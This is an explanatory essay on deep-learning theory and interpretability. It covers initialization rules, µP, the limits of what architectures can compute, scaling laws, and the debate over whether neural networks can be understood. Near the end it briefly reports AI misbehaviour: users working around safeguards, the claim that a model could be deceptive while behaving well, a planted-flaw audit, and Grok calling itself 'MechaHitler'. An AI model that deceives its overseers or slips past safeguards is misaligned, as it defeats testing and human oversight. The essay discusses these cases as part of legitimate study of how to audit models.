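In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues derived the 2/n rule some months before they introduced residual connections. They showed that gradients, which pass back through the same weights, follow almost the same formula. In their tests, a 22-layer image network learned with either 1/n or 2/n, though its error began to fall sooner with 2/n. A 30-layer network learned with 2/n, but with 1/n its gradients vanished and it learned nothing.

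The rule also explained why the designers of the VGG networks had trouble training their deeper versions from scratch. They had used a standard deviation of 0.01 for all the initial weights. He and colleagues calculated that, in a version with ten convolutional layers, this makes the gradient about 17,000 times smaller by the time it gets back to the second layer.

The rule predicts whether a deep network will start to learn, but not how accurate it will be. A 14-layer network trains with either 2/n or 1/n, and its error on ImageNet was 33.8% with 2/n and 33.9% with 1/n.

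*A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization* (Nguyen, 2021) replaced the original heuristic argument with a proof. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) raises the separate objection that the variance is an average over all possible random draws, and a single network may behave differently. This matters less in wider networks. By a rough calculation, the final mean square in a 50-layer network with 4,096 neurons per layer is usually within about a quarter of its target. With 100 neurons per layer, it is more often than not off by a factor of three or more.

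### How deep a plain network can go

A network also has to keep different inputs distinguishable. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how theorists track this from layer to layer. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the sums in an untrained network follow an exact bell curve, and a formula gives each layer's covariance from the previous layer's. The covariance between the sums for two inputs shows how similarly the network treats those inputs.

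If the starting weights are too small, all inputs look more and more alike from layer to layer, and gradients vanish. If the weights are too large, even similar inputs soon have nothing in common, and gradients explode. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, worked this out for convolutional networks. Let χ be the factor by which each layer multiplies a small difference. If χ is below 1, differences fade over a depth of about

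ξ = −1/ln χ

In experiments on handwritten digits, networks could be trained up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, which is about 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ = 0.99. The factor of six comes from the experiments, but χ can be calculated from the nonlinear function and the variances of the starting weights and biases, without training a network.

At χ = 1 the limit disappears. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers, without residual connections or batch normalization. They used starting matrices that preserve the length of every input exactly, not just on average. Their first version fitted its training images perfectly but did worse on new images as depth increased. According to the theory, this may be because a filter whose starting weights are spread evenly over its area blends neighbouring positions, so only the coarsest spatial pattern survives after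 many layers. Concentrating the starting weights at the centre of each filter removed the problem.

This 2018 result was a success for the theory. It showed that a very deep convolutional network can train without the two components that researchers had thought it needed, but it didn't make 10,000-layer networks useful.

*Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, a research blog post, applies similar theory to DyT and Derf, the S-shaped functions that replace normalization. It predicts that gradients in these networks grow much faster from the last layer to the first than they do with layer normalization, which could make training unstable. The large Llama models still trained well with DyT, so the predicted weakness doesn't prevent successful training at that depth. But they needed carefully chosen starting values, which is consistent with a design that has a smaller margin for error.

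### One learning rate for every width

The maximal update parameterization, or µP, predicts something about training itself. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large or small its gradient is. Learned changes add up, so a single step can change the sum in a neuron with n inputs of size 1 by about

change in the sum = n × η

With a learning rate of 0.001, this is 0.26 for 256 inputs and 4.1 for 4,096. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore far too high for the wide one. Simon and colleagues show the effect in transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. With standard settings, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, but with µP it hardly changes.

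Lowering the learning rate for the whole network isn't a good solution, because not every weight belongs to a sum over n inputs. An embedding matrix supplies one column per token, and the size of a step in that column doesn't depend on the width. A learning rate low enough for the hidden layers would make the embeddings learn too slowly. µP therefore has a separate rule for each kind of matrix. With Adam, the rules for a network of width n are

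| Matrix | Size of starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | same at every width | same at every width |
| Hidden layers | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

µP starts the output matrix with smaller weights because training makes the hidden activations line up with them. The products then stop cancelling when summed, so with starting weights of size 1/√n, the output would grow as √n, where n is the network's width. The same reasoning applies to attention scores. Unrelated queries and keys with d entries have a dot product of about √d, but related ones can reach about d, so µP divides scores by d instead of the usual √d.

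A team can thus tune a small model and calculate the settings for a large one. If the best hidden learning rate at width 256 is 0.004, at width 4,096 it should be 0.00025, while the embedding keeps 0.004. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues tested this by tuning a model with 40 million parameters and transferring its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model. This comparison is a little loose because the two models could also differ in other details of their training, so the curves of loss against learning rate are more direct evidence.

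The theory behind µP also explains why designers have so little choice of scaling rule. According to Simon and colleagues, every rule that keeps the network from exploding or getting stuck leads to one of two limits as width grows, lazy training or feature learning. A designer who wants the network to learn features at any width has to use µP or something equivalent.

But the theorem covers only infinitely wide networks. It guarantees that the best learning rate settles as width grows, but doesn't specify the width at which this happens. If the rate kept drifting until width 100,000, the theorem would still be true, but tuning a model of width 256 would be useless. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point to early evidence that a few spectral properties of the network settle quickly under µP and largely determine the best settings, which would explain why transfer works in practice.

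Theory is even less settled on depth, where it has narrowed the choice of scaling rule to two but can't determine which is better. Reflection's researchers divide the summed outputs of L residual blocks in Beam by √L, which suits unrelated outputs. If the outputs all point the same way, they add up to L times one output, so designers can also divide by L. For 64 blocks, that means dividing by 8 or by 64. Both rules give a well-behaved limit as depth grows, but Simon and colleagues report that transformers trained under them arrive at qualitatively different solutions, and the researchers don't know which limit matters more.

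### Tracking whether a count is odd or even

Theory can also show that a design cannot do a task, however long it trains. A simple example is parity, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd.

A linear recurrent network keeps a memory s and updates it at every token:

new s = a × old s + b

where a and b depend on the token. To solve parity, start with s = 1 and set b = 0 throughout. Let a be 1 for a zero and −1 for a one. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the memory goes through −1, −1, 1 and −1. The final −1 means that the count is odd, and the method works for strings of any length.

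Many of these networks can't use this solution because they restrict a to between 0 and 1, so that old information fades smoothly. If such a network has a = 0.5 and b = 1, starts from 0 and reads a string of ones, its memory goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and approaches 2. Because a is positive, each change has the same sign as the one before, so the memory moves in only one direction, while the right answer alternates between odd and even. A later ReLU layer could turn the rising number into an alternating one, but each switch needs another bend in the layer's output, and a fixed number of neurons can produce only a limited number of bends.

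In 2024, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved a general version of this limit and used it to improve existing designs. DeltaNet, the linear attention design that ASI-ARCH started from, corrects its memory by at most the full error, and they allowed corrections of up to twice the error. If the memory returns 3 for a key whose value should be 0, the network can subtract 6 and get −3, which is the change of sign that parity requires. The larger correction adds no parameters, and networks that used it solved parity and did better on other tasks that involve tracking a changing state. In language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the change left general performance about the same and showed some promise on code and mathematics.

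In this case, researchers used theory to identify an ability the model lacked, find the number responsible and devise an easy fix that worked. The fix helped only slightly on ordinary text, probably because little of it requires a model to count ones.

Following a ball under shuffled cups is harder, because a network that only rescales each number in its memory separately can't move a value from one place to another. The doubled correction can move values. For two numbers and the key (0.71, −0.71), it is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two numbers. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow all possible shuffles of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Many linear recurrent networks have the same limit.

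Transformers can represent parity, but the solution is fragile. If attention averages over n tokens, changing one token changes the average by only 1/n, and later layers have to turn that difference into the opposite answer even as it shrinks with longer inputs. OpenAI's sparse model had a similar weakness when it confused a long nested list with a short flat one.

### Looking up individual tokens

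Transformers have an advantage over linear recurrent networks at recall. A transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, while a linear recurrent network's memory has a fixed size. A memory that is a 128 by 128 matrix can return exact values for at most 128 unrelated keys, because only 128 directions can be at right angles to one another. Further keys overlap with existing ones and interfere with them, like the features in the pentagon example.

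Better training can't remove this limit. It is one reason the strong open models of 2026 all keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens. It also makes hybrids of the two designs attractive, since one kind of layer can track a state and the other can look up earlier tokens. But the theory doesn't predict the best ratio of the two, which depends on how often real text requires each ability.

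Knowing what a design can compute isn't enough to predict which design will win. An older recurrent network such as the LSTM, which applies a nonlinear function at every token, can in principle follow the shuffled cups for as long as they move. It is better than a transformer in that respect, but transformers replaced it. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), an essay on a researcher's blog, attributes this to problems with training. The LSTM processes tokens one after another, which wastes most of a GPU's capacity, and its gradients pass back through every step. If each step shrank the gradient by just 1%, only about 0.004% would be left after 1,000 tokens. The essay argues that such a bottleneck can keep an architecture from reaching the range where more compute reliably improves it.

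### Why the loss follows a power law

Within that range, scaling laws forecast the loss well, as they did for Beam. But each law describes one family of designs, and researchers have to train several models from that family to fit the law.

Extrapolation can also miss a late reversal. Suppose design A has a reducible loss of C^−0.05, where C is compute measured in units of the smallest run, and design B has a reducible loss of 1.05 × C^−0.055. B's loss starts out 5% higher and matches A's only when compute has grown about 17,000-fold. A theory that predicted the exponents would reveal B's advantage before anyone had trained it at scale.

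Theorists have several explanations for the power law. One starts from the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs vary along d independent directions, and a network with N parameters divides this space into about N cells. The width of a cell is then proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight line through each cell, its error grows with the square of the cell's width, and its squared error with the fourth power:

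loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Another explanation treats language as a long list of separate skills, which models learn in order from the most common to the rarest. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−1.1. If a model with N parameters learns roughly N skills, the skills it lacks add a loss proportional to N^−0.1.

The first explanation gives the same exponent of −0.1 if d is 40. A researcher who observes −0.1 can make either explanation fit by choosing d or the list of frequencies to match, so the agreement is weak evidence for either. Testing them requires measuring these quantities in the data first and then predicting the exponent. Simon and colleagues write that no framework can do this robustly in realistic settings, though they see recent progress.

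In both explanations, the exponent comes from the data. That would fit *Olmo Hybrid*, which found no clear difference in exponents between its three designs. But Simon and colleagues also mention work in which the architecture and the optimizer may affect the exponent. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a LessWrong post by a researcher in the field, explains that theorists care about the exponent because a theory has to account for the data, the architecture and the training method to predict it, so one that predicts it correctly has probably identified the right concepts.

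### A proposed mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want to build such a theory. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Their theory would likewise predict averages over many weights and examples. They offer five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

- simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly
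- limits of infinite width or depth, which remove distracting detail
- simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws and the neural feature ansatz
- theories of hyperparameters, with µP as the main example
- behaviour that recurs across different architectures and kinds of data

A network without nonlinear functions is one of the solvable cases. Suppose a two-layer network of this kind is trained on a task with a rule of strength s. If the layers start in balance, the learned strength p grows at a rate of 2p(s − p). If p starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a rule of strength 4 at time 1.04 and a rule of strength 1 at time 3.45. The network learns its strongest rules first, one after another. Networks with nonlinear functions often learn simple patterns before complicated ones in a similar way.

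Simon and colleagues give an example of recurring behaviour in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They take this as encouraging for theory, since behaviour that many designs share should have a simple cause. However, a theory of what all designs have in common is less useful for choosing one, because it leaves out the differences between them.

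Much of the programme relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, which holds that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Adding width and depth improves the approximation, as a finer grid does in the weather model. A finite network needs less computation than a larger one but usually performs worse.

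The hypothesis has some support in simple cases. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that residual networks without nonlinear functions reach the same limit whether width or depth goes to infinity first, even after several steps of training. The error from finite depth shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, so halving the error takes four times as many layers.

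Simon and colleagues also say that a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit in any other way. This condition makes the hypothesis hard to refute. For instance, training with large steps keeps the loss from curving too sharply, which sometimes improves performance on new data. Infinitely small steps don't have this effect on their own, but researchers have reproduced training with large steps as smooth training plus a penalty on curvature. The benefit therefore doesn't require finite steps, and the example doesn't refute the hypothesis. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis still lacks a precise statement.

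### Objections to the programme

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical reply to Simon and colleagues, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained known facts and has produced little of practical use. The reviewer accepts µP as an exception but says people could have found its rules by experiment or derived them from simple toy models. The derivation above supports the point about toy models, since it needs only a few sums over n inputs. Still, a short argument that saves a company most of its tuning runs is useful theory, and Imbue, the company where Simon works, says in its summary of Simon and colleagues' paper that µP is now used to train large language models. Supporters of learning mechanics have more difficulty naming a second example of comparable value.

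The reviewer also thinks the title is overstated. Even a successful learning mechanics would describe averages over a network without recovering the algorithm a particular network had learned. Simon and colleagues leave that work to interpretability research, so the disagreement is partly about what should count as a theory of deep learning.

A commenter on the review draws a different lesson from the lack of applications. If sophisticated theories of training fail to explain leading models, the commenter argues, the explanation probably lies in the data. The reviewer replies that the learner must matter too, since a rock can't generalize from any amount of data. *thoughts on learning mechanics* calls for a theory of data but reports no satisfying one so far. The closest candidates assume that the right answer depends on only a few directions in the input, which doesn't come close to describing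 English or computer code.

### Two untried designs

A designer would most like to know which of two designs will do better on a given dataset before training either of them. The nearest thing to an answer comes from lazy networks. In this regime, everything depends on a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

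K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f lists how fast the output rises with each weight. In the toy network at the start, the output for the input (1, 2, 3) rises with A's three weights at rates of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and with A's output weight at a rate of 0.4. For the input (1, 0, 0), the rates are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. B's weights have no effect on either output. The kernel is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.45. Multiplying this by the learning rate of 0.1 and the error of 0.8 gives the predicted effect of training on the first input, which is a rise of 0.036 in the output for the second, compared with an actual rise of 0.037.

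The kernel depends on the architecture and the starting weights, so a researcher can compute it without training. Combined with the statistics of a dataset, it gives accurate predictions of how well a lazy network will do on new examples. In principle, a researcher could use these predictions to rank two untried designs. But practical networks learn features, which changes their kernels. Simon and colleagues note that lazy theory is often too pessimistic about how much data such networks need. Ranking two designs by their starting kernels could easily give the wrong order if one is better at learning features.

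Simon and colleagues list ten open problems for the next decade, which include parts of what is missing. They ask for solvable models with nonlinear functions that could explain normalization, residual connections, attention and gating, for a way to predict the exponents of scaling laws, and for a theory of natural data. One of the ten problems is to explain what makes a good optimizer, but none is directly about what makes a good architecture.

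The differences that designers care about are also small. Shazeer had to train feedforward blocks with and without gating to find out that gating helps, and someone with a new block today would have to train it and compare.

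## What follows from designing without a full theory

When people say nobody understands neural networks, they may mean that nobody knows why a design trains well, what algorithm its weights carry out, or what the trained network will do on untested inputs. Researchers can learn a lot about one of these and still know little about the others.

The 2/n rule for starting weights explains why one 30-layer network learns and another doesn't, but not what the first one computes after training. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out nearly everything a small transformer does to add numbers modulo 113, but their account doesn't explain why that design learns well. That network has so few possible inputs that a computer could check every answer without anyone examining the weights. A language model has too many possible inputs for this. Reflection's researchers predicted Beam's average loss without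 knowing why loss follows a power law, but they couldn't use this to predict how Beam would answer any particular question.

Even a fully understood algorithm can produce surprises. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, but they couldn't have worked out its moves without running it. If they could have, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves.

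### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an influential older paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he said this because the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. According to Synced (2017), Rahimi granted that both alchemy and machine learning work up to a point.

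Yann LeCun of Facebook called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study a complex one only when it has practical importance.

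LeCun also thought the charge was dangerous. He wrote that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

This is a good argument against waiting for a theory, but Rahimi's later proposals could be followed without one. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on a 2018 talk, Rahimi and several colleagues recommended removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works, and running basic sanity tests on the results. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding and was helping to organise a workshop on the theory of deep learning.

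Developers still follow Rahimi's advice only in part. Most of the claims in Türkoğlu's sample of technical reports lacked a comparison that varied only the factor in question. Simon and colleagues, who expect a theory, wrote in 2026 that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science".

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares early cryptography, before the work of Claude Shannon and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. Early cryptography is a less comforting precedent than the steam engine, because running a steam engine shows that it works, while a cipher can seem secure long after somebody has broken it.

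### Grown, not built

Another common comparison, with growing a plant, is about what methods produce, whereas the alchemy dispute was about how people find them. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that someone can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

Yudkowsky, who coined "giant inscrutable matrices", and Soares use the comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and the eleventh, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", takes up the older charge. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone.

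Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experts know the weights, the activations and the training procedure, but they think this knowledge is at the wrong level. They compare it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The explanation would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone understand what the gears do.

Yudkowsky and Soares admire one piece of interpretability research. Llama 3.1 8B had answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked for the strongest activations, especially at the word "bigger". Automatic summaries linked some of them to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky points out, though,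 that the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He and Soares guess that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from the same premise but is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he quotes a favourite saying of Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but don't design the structure that results. Writing in 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

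Neither forecast is based on a measurement of how much of a model people understand. Amodei mentions more than 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet and suggests that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. But a count of features is a poor measure of progress, because sparse autoencoders also find readable features in random networks.

Yudkowsky doesn't think understanding is impossible either. In the essay on MIRI's website, he writes that he doesn't claim any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The disagreement is mainly about how much time there is and how to use it. Amodei wants more interpretability research, disclosure rules for AI companies and export controls on chips, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence.

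### Would anything else be easier to read?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by 1a3orn on the forum LessWrong, argues against replacing matrices with something else to make AI systems easier to understand. The post accepts that the raw numbers are unintelligible, but argues that matrix operations are easier to understand than any other known way of building general intelligence, including brains. It also argues that most of the difficulty comes from the subject matter, so any system that predicted all human text as well as GPT-4 would be complicated.

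John Wentworth made a related argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand because of its labels, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same kind of diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep. If the labels were random strings, a reader would have to work out what each variable stands for, as with a neuron.

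A reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that size matters, because five unlabelled variables are much easier to work out than 5,000. The reviewer granted that a trillion may be as hopeless as a quadrillion, but also expects that logical or probabilistic systems would need billions of unlabelled parts to match the abilities of large networks. If so, the small diagrams in textbooks are a poor guide to how readable such a system would be.

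A different objection to 1a3orn's post was that if interpretability can turn a network into a readable program, people could in principle have written that program directly. The reply is that such a program may exist but be impractical to find. For example, any ReLU network is equivalent to some decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. But the tree can be enormous, and a direct search for it might never finish.

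OpenAI's sparse transformers provide some evidence on this dispute. Their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models that predicted the same kind of text equally well, so the subject matter can't be the only reason dense models are hard to read. But the sparse models are also matrices trained by gradient steps, so the experiment supports changing how people train matrices more than it supports abandoning them. Training them this way takes a lot of computing power.

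### Understanding the recipe instead

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest looking for understanding in a network's architecture, loss function and learning rule rather than in its trained weights. They think people need a compact description to understand something, and only these three have one. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights.

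They explain this with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects is more like Go, because much of what people know about the world is a collection of particular facts that can't be derived from a general principle. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them.

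This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will replace a large model with a page of rules, but a weaker reason to doubt that people can understand how the model uses the information it stores. Someone can understand how a dictionary works without a short formula for its definitions. Similarly, researchers could show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used "spider" as an intermediate step in finding the number of legs without listing everything the model stores about animals. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

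They also overstate how well people understand the recipe when they write that people "undeniably understand" the code and can therefore make useful changes. People know what each line does, but they often can't predict whether a change will help. Narang and colleagues found that most of the published changes they tried brought no meaningful improvement. Batch normalization is only a few lines long, and researchers still disagree about why it works.

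### From noise-like weights to no structure

Weights that look random may still contain learned structure, because that structure does not always show up in the entries or in the tests people apply to them. For example, the embedding in the network for modular addition looked like noise until researchers applied a Fourier transform.

The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces the complaint that weights are meaningless numbers back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988. Like *Visualizing Weights*, it compares the weights to a compiled program. It argues that our inability to write them by hand doesn't mean we can't understand them.

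The author also reports an experiment on hidden structure. A language model told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red can answer questions about both her belief and the real cup. The author found a few directions in the activations that select which of the two a question is about. Changing them swapped the answers without changing the stored colours. But the author used training to find the right change, so the result needs a control showing that the same training can't force such a swap in an unsuitable part of the model.

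The comparison with software has a limit, which the essay acknowledges. A compiled program comes from source code that people wrote, so a readable version existed, but a network's weights have no such source. Some of the weights may be interference that serves no purpose, in which case they have no readable version to recover.

### From trial and error to no explanation

Trial and error can find things that have a general cause, so finding something this way doesn't rule out an explanation. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, suggests a useful test, which is to look for regularities. Long before chemistry, people could see that fire burned in much the same way in many places, which hinted that there was something to understand, whereas last week's winning lottery numbers show no such regularity.

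Gating probably helps for a reason, since it has worked in more than one setting. Shazeer found that it helped in feedforward blocks, and Qiu and colleagues found that it helped after attention in much larger models. A change that beat the baseline once, in one team's code, may have done so by luck, as it would if it were the best of 30 useless changes.

An explanation doesn't have to be short or complete. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people came to understand fire without being able to predict which ember would drift off first. They also doubt that a model like ChatGPT must have a description that is both short and complete, because the same behaviour could come from machinery in a thousand different places.

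### From short code to an understood system

People who know the code of an ordinary program can find the instructions behind anything it does. They can't do this for a neural network, because its code only specifies how to change the weights, and the data determine what those changes are. Someone with the code, the data and enough computers could repeat the training exactly and still not know what the network had learned.

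Misunderstanding how neural networks are developed affects whom people blame when a system misbehaves. On July 8, 2025, the chatbot Grok 3 started calling itself "MechaHitler". With ordinary software, somebody would have had to write that behaviour in. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people will interpret the episode differently depending on whether they think Grok's builders instructed it to do this or know that developers grow such systems.

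### From steam engines to a coming theory

LeCun's examples show that a theory can follow an invention. They would show that a theory of neural networks will follow only if they were typical and neural networks resembled them in the ways that made a theory possible. A list of inventions that acquired theories can't show that they are typical, because it leaves out the inventions that didn't.

We also can't infer much from the examples about how long a theory might take. Sadi Carnot published a theory of heat engines in 1824, 55 years after James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. A wait that long would not reassure Amodei. A theory also doesn't always give people what they wanted. Chemistry, which eventually replaced alchemy, explained why the alchemists' methods could never make gold.

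Physicists can describe a gas by a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording dispute the comparison between a gas and a brain. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by its whole history. The same objection applies to any theory of what a trained network has learned. It is a weaker objection to learning mechanics, whose goal is to predict averages such as the loss.

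Simon and colleagues also mention steam engines and aeroplanes, but mainly to argue that a theory would be valuable. To argue that one is coming, they rely on results such as µP, which is better evidence than the analogies because it concerns neural networks. They answer the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory by noting that large, successful networks are recent and that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly. This makes further partial theories likely, but it doesn't show that any of them will let a designer choose between two architectures without training them.

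### What tests can certify

Until there is a full theory, or a readable account of what a model does, people have to judge the model mainly by testing it. Suppose a model gives 3,000 acceptable answers in a row to randomly chosen questions. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05), so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. To lower this limit to one in a million, they would need about three million answers without a failure. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answered 100 million questions a day could fail about 100 times a day.

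The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. People who want to get around a model's safeguards deliberately ask unusual questions, and Amodei notes that developers can discover whether a model is vulnerable to them only by trying attacks. He also says that a model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether it is deceptive, and compares relying on behaviour to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists.

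According to Amodei, companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical work because they can't put firm limits on its errors. The law can also be an obstacle, since lenders, for example, may have to explain their mortgage decisions. Tests can partly help. *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out that someone can give a model the same case twice with only the name changed, which is impossible with a human judge who remembers the first case. A different answer would show that the name mattered, but identical answers wouldn't explain why the model refused an application.

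When testers can read a model's mechanism, they can use it to choose which inputs to try. OpenAI's sparse model might have passed thousands of tests with short lists, but Gao and colleagues could see from its bracket circuit that they should try long ones.

One good clue may be enough to find a flaw in a model, but showing that the model has no dangerous behaviour is much harder, because it requires an account that leaves out nothing important. The six pieces of a small model that were isolated earlier seemed to explain why it predicted "her", but that explanation failed when an adversary restored parts of the rest of the model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one found it, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. But they knew there was a flaw to find. Someone certifying a model as safe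 would also need to know how often the tools miss one.

Many interpretability methods assume that features are directions in activation space and that only a few are active at once. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics, a theory of training, will show when these assumptions hold.

Governments have already received misleading claims about how well people understand neural networks. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Neel Nanda said almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. They also report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later acknowledged that it wasn't true. Simon and colleagues argue that a technology nobody can clearly describe is difficult to regulate. Amodei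 opposes, for now, requiring companies to inspect their models' internals, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead have companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.
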